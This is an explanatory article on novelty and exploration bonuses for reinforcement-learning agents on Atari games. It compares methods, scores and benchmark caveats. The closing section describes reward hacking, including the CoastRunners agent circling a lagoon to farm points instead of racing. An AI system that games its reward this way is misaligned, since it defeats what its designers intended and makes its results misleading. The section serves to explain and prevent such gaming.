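The encoder comes from an inverse model like the one in the curiosity module. A small experiment without game reward shows why the choice of encoder matters. An agent moved through random mazes in which every piece of wall changed colour at every step, so it practically never saw the same screen twice. With features from a random, untrained encoder, the agent learned to avoid the walls, because hitting one ended the episode, but it could collect the bonus by stepping back and forth between two cells. An agent with plain RND did not explore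 the mazes either. With features from the inverse model, the agent followed each corridor to its end, often for dozens of steps, before turning back. However, an inverse model compares only two successive screens, so it may miss effects of an action that take longer to appear.

Never Give Up also multiplies the episodic bonus by a factor for lifetime novelty. To compute this factor, the program takes the RND error for the current screen, subtracts the running average of such errors, divides by their standard deviation, adds 1, and limits the result to between 1 and 5. The agent receives triple the episodic bonus for a screen whose error is two standard deviations above average, and the unmultiplied bonus for a screen whose error is average or below. As the agent becomes familiar with the whole game, the factor settles towards 1, but the episodic bonus resets every episode.

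### Choosing the weight

Designers have mostly chosen the weight β by trying a few values, which are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the two rewards. Bellemare and colleagues used 0.05 with DQN and 0.01 with A3C, an algorithm that learns the policy and the forecasts separately. In Montezuma's Revenge, Stanton and Clune multiplied the clipped game reward by 0.25 and the bonus by 0.75, so a new tile was worth three times as much as picking up the key. Burda and colleagues gave the clipped game reward a weight of 2 and the normalised bonus a weight of 1.

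With A3C, Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to the game reward and then clipped the sum. If the agent scores and reaches a new screen on the same step, the game reward alone reaches the limit, so clipping removes the bonus. Clipping the game reward before adding the bonus avoids this.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested maximum weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the novelty bonus on eight games. A weight of 0.3 gave the best average on the three games that are hard to explore. The weight made little difference on the five games with dense rewards, where the game reward arrives often enough to guide learning. The researchers warn that the right value depends on the scale of the game reward, so a weight that works in one game may fail in another where points come in thousands.

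### Two forecasts for two rewards

The game reward and the bonus behave differently. The rule for the game reward stays the same throughout training, whereas the bonus for a given screen keeps changing. Burda and colleagues therefore trained a network with two outputs, one that forecasts the return from the game reward and one that forecasts the return from the bonus. Because a return is a sum, the two forecasts add up to the forecast for the combined reward:

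V = V(game) + V(bonus)

Surprisingly, predicting the game return and the novelty return with separate outputs did not help by itself. When both returns ended at game over and had the same discount factor, a single output did slightly better. The split is useful because it lets the designer choose a different time horizon for each reward.

Burda and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.999 for the game reward and 0.99 for the bonus, so the agent looks much further ahead for points than for novelty. In Montezuma's Revenge, where hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next, raising the game reward's γ from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results. Raising the bonus's γ to 0.999 as well made them worse. This second result is hard to interpret because agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms with 0.999 than with 0.99.

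### When the agent dies

The designer also has to decide whether the bonus return stops at game over. Suppose an agent can jump into an unexplored room, and the jump succeeds one time in five. The expected further bonus is 10 if the agent stays put and 40 if the jump succeeds. If the jump fails, the game ends. With a return that stops at game over, the jump is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the agent stays put. But a new game begins after a failure. If the return continues into that game and the expected bonus from there is 8, the jump is worth 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 8 = 14.4, so the agent should jump.

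Only when forecasting the bonus, the program treats the first screen of the next game as if it followed the last screen of the old one, so the return continues past game over. The game-reward forecast still has to stop at game over. Otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again in the next game.

Agents trained only on the novelty bonus found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge when the return continued past game over than when it ended there. Adding the game reward reduced this advantage, and the average score was about the same either way. Burda and colleagues suggest that the game reward already preserves useful behaviour.

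Ending the episode before game over can do more harm. Bellemare and colleagues report that their A3C agent with pseudo-counts averaged 1,127 points in Montezuma's Revenge when an episode lasted the whole game, and 143 when it ended at each lost life. They present the comparison as anecdotal, and where the episode ended affected the game reward as well as the bonus.

### A bonus that does not fade changes the task

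Count-based bonuses for the first n visits to a state total about 2√n, or an average of 2/√n per visit. The average is about 0.2 over 100 visits and 0.002 over a million. If the agent keeps learning, the game reward eventually determines which policy is best. But the agent then relies on random actions to explore, even if it has not yet found the rewards that matter.

An episodic bonus avoids this because the agent can earn it again in every game, but for the same reason the bonus never stops influencing the policy, and the best policy for the combined reward can differ from the best policy for the game. Suppose an agent can earn a weighted bonus of 0.3 per step by wandering through rooms it has not yet visited in this game. If it takes a ten-step detour through familiar rooms, it loses about 2.9 in discounted bonus at γ = 0.99. It will not make that detour for a game reward of 1, however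 long it trains.

Such a bonus also depends on the past. The agent receives a large bonus the first time it visits a screen and little the second time, but it cannot tell from the screen alone which visit this is. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore gave their agent a network with memory and added the previous bonus, game reward and action to its inputs.

Adding a bonus changes the task, so "Never Give Up" trains 32 policies in one network. Each policy has its own weight on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3, and a number in the input tells the network which policy to follow. The policy with weight 0 maximises the game reward alone and has a discount factor of 0.997. The discount factor falls to 0.99 for the policy with the greatest weight, whose rewards come often and vary little in size. To turn exploration off, the designer runs the policy with weight 0.

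Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained a series of policies, ranging from one that explores to one that plays for points. They used more than two because the policies at either end can behave very differently, and small steps between them make training more efficient. The exploring policies help the others mainly through shared network weights. When each policy also learned from the others' experience, the average score on the hard games fell slightly.

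The zero-weight policy lets the agent play without pursuing the bonus, which helped in Pong. The full agent's zero-weight policy won by almost twenty points, while an agent with a single policy and a bonus weight of 0.3 lost by about nine on average. On Breakout and Beam Rider, however, the full agent scored well below R2D2, the agent it builds on, possibly because learning about the bonus still interferes with the shared network. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy with the greatest bonus weight scored higher than the zero-weight policy, which had failed to learn the long sequences of moves that the exploring policy had found.

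### Bonuses that preserve the best policy

Other researchers have tried to change the bonus so that it cannot alter which policy is best. Potential-based shaping guarantees this for hand-written rewards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to extend that guarantee to novelty bonuses, using RND as the bonus in every case and Montezuma's Revenge as the test game.

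Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), from 2024, adds the bonus as usual, then subtracts all of it on the last step of the episode. Because of discounting, the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows with the number of steps since the bonus was given. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 100 steps takes a penalty of about 2.7. Episodes in the experiment could last 4,500 steps, which requires a penalty on the order of 10¹⁹. Penalties this large disrupted learning so badly that the agents stood still and never scored. The method had worked in earlier tests, where the longest episodes had 640 steps.

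Generalized reward matching (GRM), also from 2024, cancels each bonus with a penalty after a fixed delay. Forbes and colleagues found that shorter delays worked better. With the shortest delay, a bonus of 1 is followed one step later by a penalty of about 1.01. Even so, agents with GRM scored significantly lower than agents with the plain RND bonus.

Both methods are also limited by the guarantee itself, which depends on making the total discounted bonus independent of what the agent does from any point on. A policy that explores then earns no more bonus in the long run than one that does not. This removes the incentive to chase novelty at the expense of the game, but it also removes much of the information that made the bonus useful.

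Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), from 2022, adds the bonus unchanged at first, then steadily lowers its weight to zero so the agent finishes training on the game reward alone. Forbes and colleagues set the weight to reach zero halfway through training. The agents did well early on, but their scores fell quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered.

The 2025 method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where it would reverse a preference based on the game reward. It relies on separate forecasts for the two rewards, as in RND. For each action, the program compares two quantities:

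- the return the agent expects from the game if it takes this action, compared with what its current policy earns on average from the same state
- the same comparison for the game reward and the bonus combined

If an action is worse than average for the game but looks at least average once the bonus is included, the program lowers the bonus until the action falls just short of the average. If the action is at least average for the game but looks worse than average with the bonus, the program raises the bonus until the action equals the average. Otherwise, the bonus stays the same.

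Suppose the current policy has an expected return of 10 from the game and 2 from future bonuses, for a total of 12. One action would lower the game return to 9 but give a bonus of 1 now and lead to bonuses worth 3 later. The agent would prefer this action because its total is 13. ADOPS replaces the immediate bonus of 1 with a tiny negative number, which brings the total just below 12. Another action has a game return of 11 but leads to bonuses worth only 0.5, so its total is 11.5. ADOPS adds 0.5 so that the agent does not learn to avoid this action.

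Forbes and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way ends up with an optimal policy for the game. Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS works even if episodes never end, and it allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions. The proof assumes correct forecasts and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. A real agent has only estimates, which are least accurate early in training, when exploration matters most. A variant called ADOPES therefore starts with the plain bonus and phases in the corrections during training.

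ADOPES and ADOPS both scored significantly higher than PIES, and higher than PBIM and GRM. They also averaged higher than plain RND, but by a smaller margin, and only the difference for ADOPES was statistically significant (p = 0.038, with 20 runs for each method). Halving the bonus weight in plain RND might achieve part of that gain. When Forbes and colleagues halved the weight in ADOPES, the agents learned faster, which suggests that the standard RND weight was too high for this game. They did not run plain RND at half weight, but a designer who already uses it could try that before adding the corrections.

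## What novelty bonuses have achieved on Atari games

Novelty bonuses have made the greatest difference in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, where agents without them earn little or nothing. In most other Atari games they have changed scores little, and in some they have lowered them. Learning algorithms improved and training runs grew longer between 2016 and 2022, so a high score from an agent with a bonus does not by itself show how much the bonus contributed.

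### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!

Montezuma's Revenge has three levels of 24 rooms each, and the number of rooms an agent reaches is a good measure of how well it explores. In Pitfall!, the player hunts for treasure in a jungle full of hazards. An agent that avoids every hazard but finds no treasure scores zero. Random play scores −229, because hitting hazards loses points and the treasure is far away.

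The table gives average scores. M stands for million and B for billion.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Training frames | Runs | Sticky actions | Game state or demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no bonus | 0.02 | −84 | 200M | – | yes | no |
| DQN with pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,439 | – | 100M | 5 | yes | no |
| PPO, no bonus (2018) | 2,497 | 0 | 1.97B | 3 | yes | no |
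| PPO with RND (2018) | 8,152 | −3 | 1.97B | 3 | yes | no |
| R2D2, no bonus (2020) | 2,300 | −3.5 | 35B | 3 | no | no |
| R2D2 with RND (2020) | 10,400 | −0.5 | 35B | 3 | no | no |
| Never Give Up (2020) | 10,400 | 8,400 | 35B | 3 | no | no |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | 18,756 | about 78B | 6 | no | no |
| MEME (2022) | above 4,753 | above 6,464 | 390M | – | – | no |
| Salimans and Chen's agent (2018) | 74,500 | – | 50B | – | no | both |
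| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | | | | |

Bellemare and colleagues trained DQN agents with and without pseudo-counts for 50 million frames, about ten days of play at normal speed. They tracked which rooms each agent entered by reading the console's memory, but the agents saw only the screen. The agent without a bonus had seen two rooms of the first level by the end, while the agent with pseudo-counts had seen 15 and averaged 2,461 points. One of the five runs consistently scored 6,600 by 100 million frames.

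Pseudo-counts did not help in Pitfall!, where A3C averaged −9 without the bonus and −156 with it. An agent that explores the jungle without reaching treasure only runs into more hazards.

By 2018, better learning algorithms had matched the early pseudo-count result without a novelty bonus. PPO alone averaged 2,497 points in Montezuma's Revenge, and Burda and colleagues cite three other papers whose agents reliably reached about 2,500 without any special exploration method. Adding the RND novelty bonus to PPO raised the average to 8,152. This was the first time an agent had beaten the average human in the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level but rarely finished the level.

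The reason is that the level has six locked doors and only four keys, each of which opens one door of the agent's choice. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys for them and leave two earlier doors shut. Opening those earlier doors earns points immediately. Saving the keys earns a novelty bonus only hundreds of steps later, when the agent reaches a room it has hardly ever seen. The bonus has a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its value. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can guide short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

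RND did not help in Pitfall! either. *Never Give Up* reported the first positive average score in that game by an agent without demonstrations, hand-crafted features or changes to the state of the game. The agent had to cross 14 rooms before it received any reward, and during training it came to explore an average of 46 per episode. Its novelty bonus renews in every episode, so the agent still had an incentive to cross those rooms no matter how many times it had crossed them before.

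A simpler version of the agent, with a single policy and no lifetime novelty factor, did better still, averaging 15,200 points in Pitfall!. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest three reasons why lifetime novelty slowed learning in this game. Many rooms look alike, so a new room earns little extra reward. An on-screen timer keeps changing, which makes familiar rooms look new. Agents trained with RND also tend to stay close to danger, and Pitfall! has many dangers. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rooms differ more, the same simplified agent averaged only 3,000 points.

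### How Agent57 passed the human average in all 57 games

Never Give Up beat the average human in 51 of the 57 games. One of its failures was Surround, a game in which two players try to trap each other. It did no better than random play, while R2D2, the agent it builds on, reached the best possible score. Surround returns to its starting position whenever the player traps the opponent, so an agent rewarded for novelty gets more reward by wandering around than by trapping its opponent.

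Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reproduced this conflict in a toy game before fixing it in Agent57. An agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room of 15 by 15 cells. Touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. The policy for points should walk straight to the coin, while the policy for novelty should avoid it and visit every other cell. Never Give Up trains both policies in one network, and as the weight on the bonus grew, even the policy for points had trouble reaching the coin. Agent57 uses two separate networks, one for the return from the game and one for the return from the bonus. This made the agent much less sensitive to the weight, and in Surround it raised the score from about the level of random play to nearly perfect.

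Agent57 also stopped dividing its playing time equally among its 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight and discount factor. A controller now picks the policy for each episode:

1. It averages the game score each policy has earned in recent episodes.
2. It adds an allowance for policies it has seldom tried lately.
3. It picks the policy with the highest total. During training it instead picks at random half the time.

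The controller averages only recent episodes because the policies keep changing. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, it tended to select exploratory policies early in training and policies with longer horizons and less exploration later. In H.E.R.O., it tended to select a large bonus weight throughout training.

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human average in all 57 games. The novelty bonus was only partly responsible, because R2D2 passed the human average in 54 games without a bonus when it used the same kind of controller to choose only among discount factors. That version of R2D2 averaged 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and zero in Pitfall!, so the bonus was decisive in the games that motivated its development. Agent57 was not the best agent in Montezuma's Revenge, however. It averaged 9,352 there, while a version of Never Give Up with two networks and no controller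 averaged 11,540.

### MEME reached the same goal with 200 times less play

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human average in every game. MEME, the agent Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, needed 390 million, or about 75 days of play at normal speed. It needed fewer frames than Agent57 in every game, by a factor ranging from 9 in Road Runner to 721 in Skiing, with a median of 35.

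MEME builds on Agent57 and its novelty bonus. The main changes concern how fast and how reliably the agent learns from what it finds:

- Agents like DQN compute their targets with an older copy of the network, which keeps learning stable but delays news of a rare reward. MEME uses the current network. It skips an update if the forecast has already moved far from the older copy's and the update would push it farther.
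- Agent57 trains each policy only on the episodes that policy played. MEME trains all 32 on every episode, so a policy that plays for points can learn directly from a discovery by one that explores.
- The 32 policies have forecasts of very different sizes. MEME divides each policy's errors by their typical size, which keeps the largest from dominating the shared network.
- MEME uses a deeper network, and it chooses actions with a smoothed policy that changes more slowly than the forecasts.

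As an example of the first change, suppose the older copy predicts 10, the current network predicts 14 and the permitted distance between them is 3. MEME ignores a target of 20 but still learns from a target of 12.

In Never Give Up, sharing experience among the policies slightly lowered scores on the hard games. MEME shares experience too but needs far fewer frames, so the earlier loss probably came from unstable learning rather than from sharing. A bonus's apparent value also depends heavily on how efficiently the agent learns from it. A less efficient agent with the same kind of bonus took 200 times as long as MEME to pass the human average on every game.

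### Why the scores are hard to compare

The frame budgets in the table run from 100 million to about 78 billion, or from 19 days to 41 years of play at normal speed. The same method can score differently when it runs for longer. Burda and colleagues' 8,152 points for RND came from 128 copies of the game and about 2 billion frames. With 1,024 copies and 16 billion frames, RND averaged 10,070. *Never Give Up* uses the higher figure in its comparison with RND.

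Agent57 was tested without sticky actions, unlike PPO with RND. Salimans and Chen's agent lost most of its score when sticky actions were added, so Agent57's lead of 1,200 points over PPO with RND in Montezuma's Revenge is weak evidence of which agent explores better.

The scores also come from different points in training. Burda and colleagues reported the average score at the end of training. For Agent57, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged the scores of six runs and reported the highest value that average reached. The second method gives a higher number if an agent's score peaks before the end of training.

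Three to six runs are few for games whose scores can vary so much between runs. The score in Montezuma's Revenge rises in large steps, and an early choice, such as whether to leave the first room on the left or the right, can decide how the whole run develops. When Burda and colleagues repeated one setting with ten runs instead of five, the average differed a great deal, though they had also changed the code. Agent57 averaged 18,756 in Pitfall!, with a spread of 9,784 between runs.

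The human average is also a low standard. The person who recorded the demonstration for Salimans and Chen scored 71,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about 15 times the human average and more than seven times Agent57's score.

### Go-Explore returns to promising places

A novelty bonus gives the agent a reason to return to the edge of what it knows, but the agent still has to learn the way there. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019 and developed further in 2021, stores places the agent has reached and goes back to them directly. In its simplest form, it repeats four steps:

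1. Choose a stored place, preferring those that look promising.
2. Return to it, for example by restoring a saved state of the emulator.
3. Explore from there, for instance with random actions.
4. Store any new place, along with a way to get back to it.

Restoring the farthest position an agent has reached can reduce the number of attempts it needs. In Salimans and Chen's cliff example, one wrong step sends the agent back to the start, and a random action is right half the time at each position. An agent that acts at random and always begins at the start needs about a million attempts to get through 20 positions. If the program always restores the farthest position reached, the agent needs about two attempts for each new position, or about 40 in total.

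Go-Explore also avoids a weakness of fading bonuses. Suppose an agent finds two corridors and explores the left one first. By the time it returns, the entrance to the right one may no longer earn a bonus, even though the agent has never seen the far end of that corridor. Go-Explore keeps the entrance in its store, so the agent can return to it and explore from there.

The method depends on a rule for deciding when two screens show the same place. If the rule is too fine, every flicker counts as a new place and the store fills with near-duplicates. If it is too coarse, the program may treat a room with a key and the same room without it as one place, and never store the progress. Kapturowski and colleagues report that the 2021 version, like Agent57, achieves above-human scores across the Atari games, and that it reduces each screen to a coarse image in a way that is highly specific to Atari.

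A designer can also define places using game-specific knowledge, such as the room number and the keys the player holds. This makes the search easier but uses information that RND and Agent57 never receive. The Agent57 paper groups the 2019 version of Go-Explore with methods that avoid the exploration problem through hand-crafted features, domain knowledge or privileged training. That criticism is fair when the question is how well an agent explores an unfamiliar game, but it seems too dismissive for a designer who controls the emulator and only wants a program that can finish one game.

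### Scoring without a game reward

Some agents have scored well in Atari games even though their reward did not include the score. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the RND bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge. In the best setting, four of five runs reached a best return of 6,700 points, and one run found 21 rooms. The agents picked up keys because keys open doors to new rooms. Once picking up a given object had become routine, the bonus no longer encouraged it, so their scores were not consistently high.

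Never Give Up, trained without any game reward, beat the human average overall on five games with frequent rewards: Pong, Q*bert, Breakout, Space Invaders and Beam Rider. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say this confirms an earlier finding that curiosity and the designers' own rewards agree closely in many games. That finding came from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), in which Burda and colleagues rewarded agents only for their errors in predicting what would happen next.

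Seeking novelty often raises an agent's score, largely because losing returns the agent to familiar screens. In Breakout, an agent that keeps the ball in play breaks more bricks, and each new gap creates a pattern it has seldom seen. When it loses its last ball, the next game starts with the same full wall as every other game. An agent that looks for unfamiliar screens therefore learns to keep the ball in play, which raises its score. Games designed to hold a player's interest tend to work this way because they show new things to people who play well.

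The test is convincing only if the designer does not accidentally reward survival. If the return stops at game over and every step brings some bonus, the agent will avoid dying even if it is not seeking new screens, because a longer game brings more bonus. Burda and colleagues cite the larger study for the point that ending the bonus return at game over can leak information about the task. In their own experiment, the agents whose return continued into the next game explored more rooms, so the incentive to survive cannot explain the result.

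An agent can also survive without winning. The single-policy version of Never Give Up lost at Pong even though it received the game reward as well as a novelty bonus, while R2D2, which had no bonus, won by nearly the maximum margin of 21 points.

### A comparison that changed only the bonus

Papers that introduce a new bonus often change the learning algorithm, the network and the length of training at the same time. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) held these constant. Every agent was a version of Rainbow, an improved DQN, and trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Episodes lasted until game over, and the discount factor was 0.99.

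Ali Taïga and colleagues compared six ways of exploring:

- ε-greedy exploration, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames
- NoisyNets, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights and gives no bonus
- pseudo-counts with the simple density model that Bellemare and colleagues had used
- pseudo-counts with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel
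- the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues
- the RND bonus

They tuned every method except NoisyNets on Montezuma's Revenge, then used the same settings in the other games.

In Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy exploration did poorly. All the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points over five runs and often scored more. The oldest bonus, pseudo-counts with the simple density model, reached about 5,000 and matched the newer ones. Each method scored higher than in the paper that introduced it, mostly because these experiments used Rainbow, which learns better than the DQN variants in those papers. Three years of work on new bonuses had therefore produced little or no gain in the game on which researchers tuned them.

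The other hard games were Freeway, Gravitar, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. Agents with bonuses scored well below human level in all five. They did about as well as agents with ε-greedy exploration, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy exploration was clearly ahead. Researchers had classed these games as hard because DQN failed at them with ε-greedy exploration. A stronger learner with the same exploration did as well as the agents with bonuses, so part of the difficulty was in learning from rewards rather than finding them.

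Ali Taïga and colleagues then tested the games that earlier researchers had used to tune their agents: Asterix, Beam Rider, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Freeway. Random actions find rewards easily in all of these but Freeway. Pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game except Seaquest, while RND and the curiosity module matched ε-greedy exploration but never beat it. Only pseudo-counts did harm in the easy games, although Ali Taïga and colleagues call bonuses generally detrimental there. NoisyNets gave the most consistent results across all the games, although it did less well in Montezuma's Revenge.

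Bellemare and colleagues got similarly mixed results on a larger scale in 2016, when they trained A3C on 60 games with and without a pseudo-count bonus. The agent failed to do at least 50 percent better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it. The bonus raised the average score from 0 to 27 in Freeway, from 47 to 5,476 in Kangaroo and from 121 to 7,956 in Zaxxon. But it lowered the score from 32,613 to 15,077 in H.E.R.O. and from 34,363 to 8,706 in Up and Down. In a three-way comparison with DQN, A3C without the bonus had the best score in 26 games and A3C with it in 24.

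The study by Ali Taïga and colleagues has two main limits. First, its version of RND used only the bonus formula and left out other parts of the original method, such as the longer horizon for the game reward that had greatly improved Burda and colleagues' results. Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the same techniques might also help the other bonuses. Second, the study trained agents for 200 million frames, a tenth of what Burda and colleagues had used, so it could miss the benefit of a method that needs a billion frames to show one.

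### How far later agents answer the criticism

Two of the papers include comparisons in which the learning algorithm stays the same and training lasts much longer. Burda and colleagues ran PPO with and without RND for about 2 billion frames. *Never Give Up* compares its agent with plain R2D2, and with R2D2 plus RND, after 35 billion. Besides Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, both papers cover four other hard games:

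| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | R2D2 | R2D2 with RND | Never Give Up | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 32,500 | 19,500 | 100,000 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 2,000 | 2,700 | 1,700 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 13,300 | 15,600 | 14,100 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 6,000 | 4,300 | 4,900 | 12,327 |

With longer training, bonuses clearly helped in some hard games. RND more than quadrupled R2D2's score in Montezuma's Revenge. Never Give Up tripled R2D2's score in Private Eye and raised its Pitfall! score from about zero to 8,400. Short training therefore explains part of the negative result. Never Give Up, the newest bonus, also beat the older RND under the same conditions in two games. R2D2 with RND made no progress in Pitfall! and scored lower than plain R2D2 in Private Eye.

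Results from the other three games support Ali Taïga and colleagues. In Venture, RND raised PPO's score from zero to 1,859, but R2D2 reached 2,000 with no bonus. In Gravitar, changing the learner from PPO to R2D2 added about 10,000 points, while the bonuses added at most 2,300. In Solaris, both bonuses lowered R2D2's score.

A poorly chosen novelty bonus can lower an agent's score. Burda and colleagues ran PPO with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen and kept everything else the same as for RND. This agent averaged 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for plain PPO, because it kept crossing back and forth between two rooms, an example of the noisy-TV problem.

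Later agents reduced the losses on easier games but did not eliminate them. Never Give Up averaged 533 points in Breakout and 68,700 in Beam Rider, compared with 838 and 111,100 for the R2D2 version it builds on. Agent57 made up most of this loss, but R2D2 with a controller and no bonus had a higher median across the 57 games. Its median was 2,358 percent of the way from random play to the human average, while Agent57's was 1,933 percent. In Asteroids, R2D2 with a controller scored 431,072 and Agent57 scored 150,854. All these scores are far above human level, so the loss matters only to a designer who wants the highest possible score.

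MEME is a more direct answer to the objection about budgets. It passed the human average in every game with 390 million frames, about twice what Ali Taïga and colleagues allowed. This shows that a novelty bonus can work on a moderate budget, but it is unclear how much the bonus contributes because MEME also learns better than Rainbow in several other ways.

### Whether Atari still separates good methods from bad

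Since Agent57, passing the human average no longer distinguishes the best agents. The average over all games can also hide complete failures. In 2020, MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, had a higher mean than Agent57, about 5,660 percent of the human standard compared with 4,770. MuZero scored zero in both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, but very high scores in other games, such as 27,469 percent in Beam Rider, raised its mean. When each game's score is capped at 100 percent, Agent57 averages 100 percent and MuZero 89.9 percent.

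Methods still differ in how many frames they need, as MEME's lead over Agent57 shows. But a frame budget can be too small to test exploration. Atari 100k, a popular benchmark for fast learning, allows 100,000 decisions, or just under two hours of play. Salimans and Chen estimate that random play in Montezuma's Revenge finds one reward in half a million steps, so a random agent would find the first key in fewer than one in five Atari 100k runs. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that this budget encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy.

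Researchers were still testing new bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge in 2025, when Forbes and colleagues' best variant, averaged over 20 runs, only narrowly beat the seven-year-old RND. Most of the scores above come from three to six runs, which is too few to distinguish methods with such close results.

### When a bonus is worth adding

The designer should first train the agent without a bonus, using the best learning algorithm available and the full training budget. If the agent regularly receives game reward and keeps improving, a bonus is more likely to lower the score than raise it. If it stops improving at a low score, the designer should look at where it gets stuck. An agent that reaches rewards but fails to learn from them, as DQN apparently did in Gravitar, needs a better learning algorithm or a longer horizon. A bonus is a good candidate when the agent never reaches the next reward,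 as in Pitfall!.

A novelty bonus helps in games where progress leads to unfamiliar screens, as when a key opens a new room. It is less suitable when success returns the player to a familiar position, as in Surround, or when a timer or another irrelevant detail keeps changing the picture. If the program can save and restore the game, and the designer can define what counts as a new place, Go-Explore may find a distant reward with less training.

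Designers who add a bonus can limit the harm it does by also training a separate policy on the game reward alone, with its own network for the game return, and using whichever policy is better. They should tune the bonus weight on at least one game or level where rewards are easy to find, as well as on the hard one, because settings tuned only on Montezuma's Revenge worked poorly elsewhere. To test whether the bonus helped, they can set its weight to zero and repeat the training with the same learner, the same number of frames and several runs of each version.

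## How agents exploit score rewards and novelty bonuses

An agent can collect a large reward, from the score or from a novelty bonus, without playing the game as the designer intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. One main source is a reward that measures the wrong thing, so that an agent can play by the rules and still miss the goal. The other is a bug in the game or the software around it that the designer did not know about, which can cause problems even when the reward is right. Designers usually fix the first by changing the reward and the second by changing the game. The distinction is blurry because the reward and the rules of the game together define the task.

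Writing a reward that no agent could hack is very hard. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines when an agent can raise its reward while doing worse at what the designer wants. The return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the reward and the designer's goal weight these frequencies differently, the agent can usually raise one while lowering the other, for example by hitting one more target and covering less of the track. Over all policies, including those that act partly at random, such a trade is impossible only if the reward or the goal is constant, or if the two rank every policy identically, as points and double points do. Other safe pairs exist when the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies. Since a harmful trade almost always exists, a designer has to ask whether the agent is likely to find one.

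### Circling for targets in CoastRunners

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case of an agent exploiting a score reward. Most people would say the goal of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by moving around the course. Clark and Amodei trained an agent on the score because they assumed it would reflect success in the race.

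The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It drove in a large circle, timed to reach each target just as it reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, the agent scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

Later accounts differ from OpenAI's post on two details. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and associate it with the Arcade Learning Environment. OpenAI's post never mentions Atari, and its description of a screenshot calls CoastRunners a web game. Clark and Amodei ran it through Universe, OpenAI's software for training and measuring agents. DeepMind (2020) presents the points for targets as a shaping reward, but in OpenAI's account they are the game's own score, which the agent exploited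 without the researchers adding anything to it.

A made-up example shows why circling can score more points than racing. Finishing the course takes 1,000 steps. The agent hits 40 targets worth 100 points each on the way and gets a 2,000-point bonus at the finish, which ends the episode. The agent can instead circle the lagoon, hitting three targets every 60 steps, until it reaches the time limit of 3,000 steps.

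| | Points per step | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the course | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 5 | 3,000 | 15,000 |

Circling lasts three times as long as racing, so without discounting, the bonus for finishing would have to exceed 11,000 points to make racing the better choice. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, circling is worth about 500 points from the start of the race and the targets along the course about 400. A bonus 1,000 steps away would have to be about 2.3 million points to make up the difference. With γ at 0.999, about 6,000 points would be enough.

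A simpler fix is to reward each target only once per race, which limits the lagoon to 300 points in total. The designer could also start a new race within the same episode, so that finishing does not cut off future rewards. Three races would earn 18,000 points. Starting new races works here only because racing earns more points per step than circling.

Clark and Amodei suggest more general remedies. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could also rate the agent's episodes. Clark and Amodei think a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. An agent could also learn from many other games that the point of a race is to finish it. They caution that this last method could teach the wrong lesson. For example, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for driving off the road might treat leaving the road as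 unimportant where it matters a great deal.

Whether an agent exploits a reward depends on the level's layout as well as the reward itself. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had no lagoon. A designer who reuses a reward on a new level therefore needs to check it again.

### Farming points in console and Atari games

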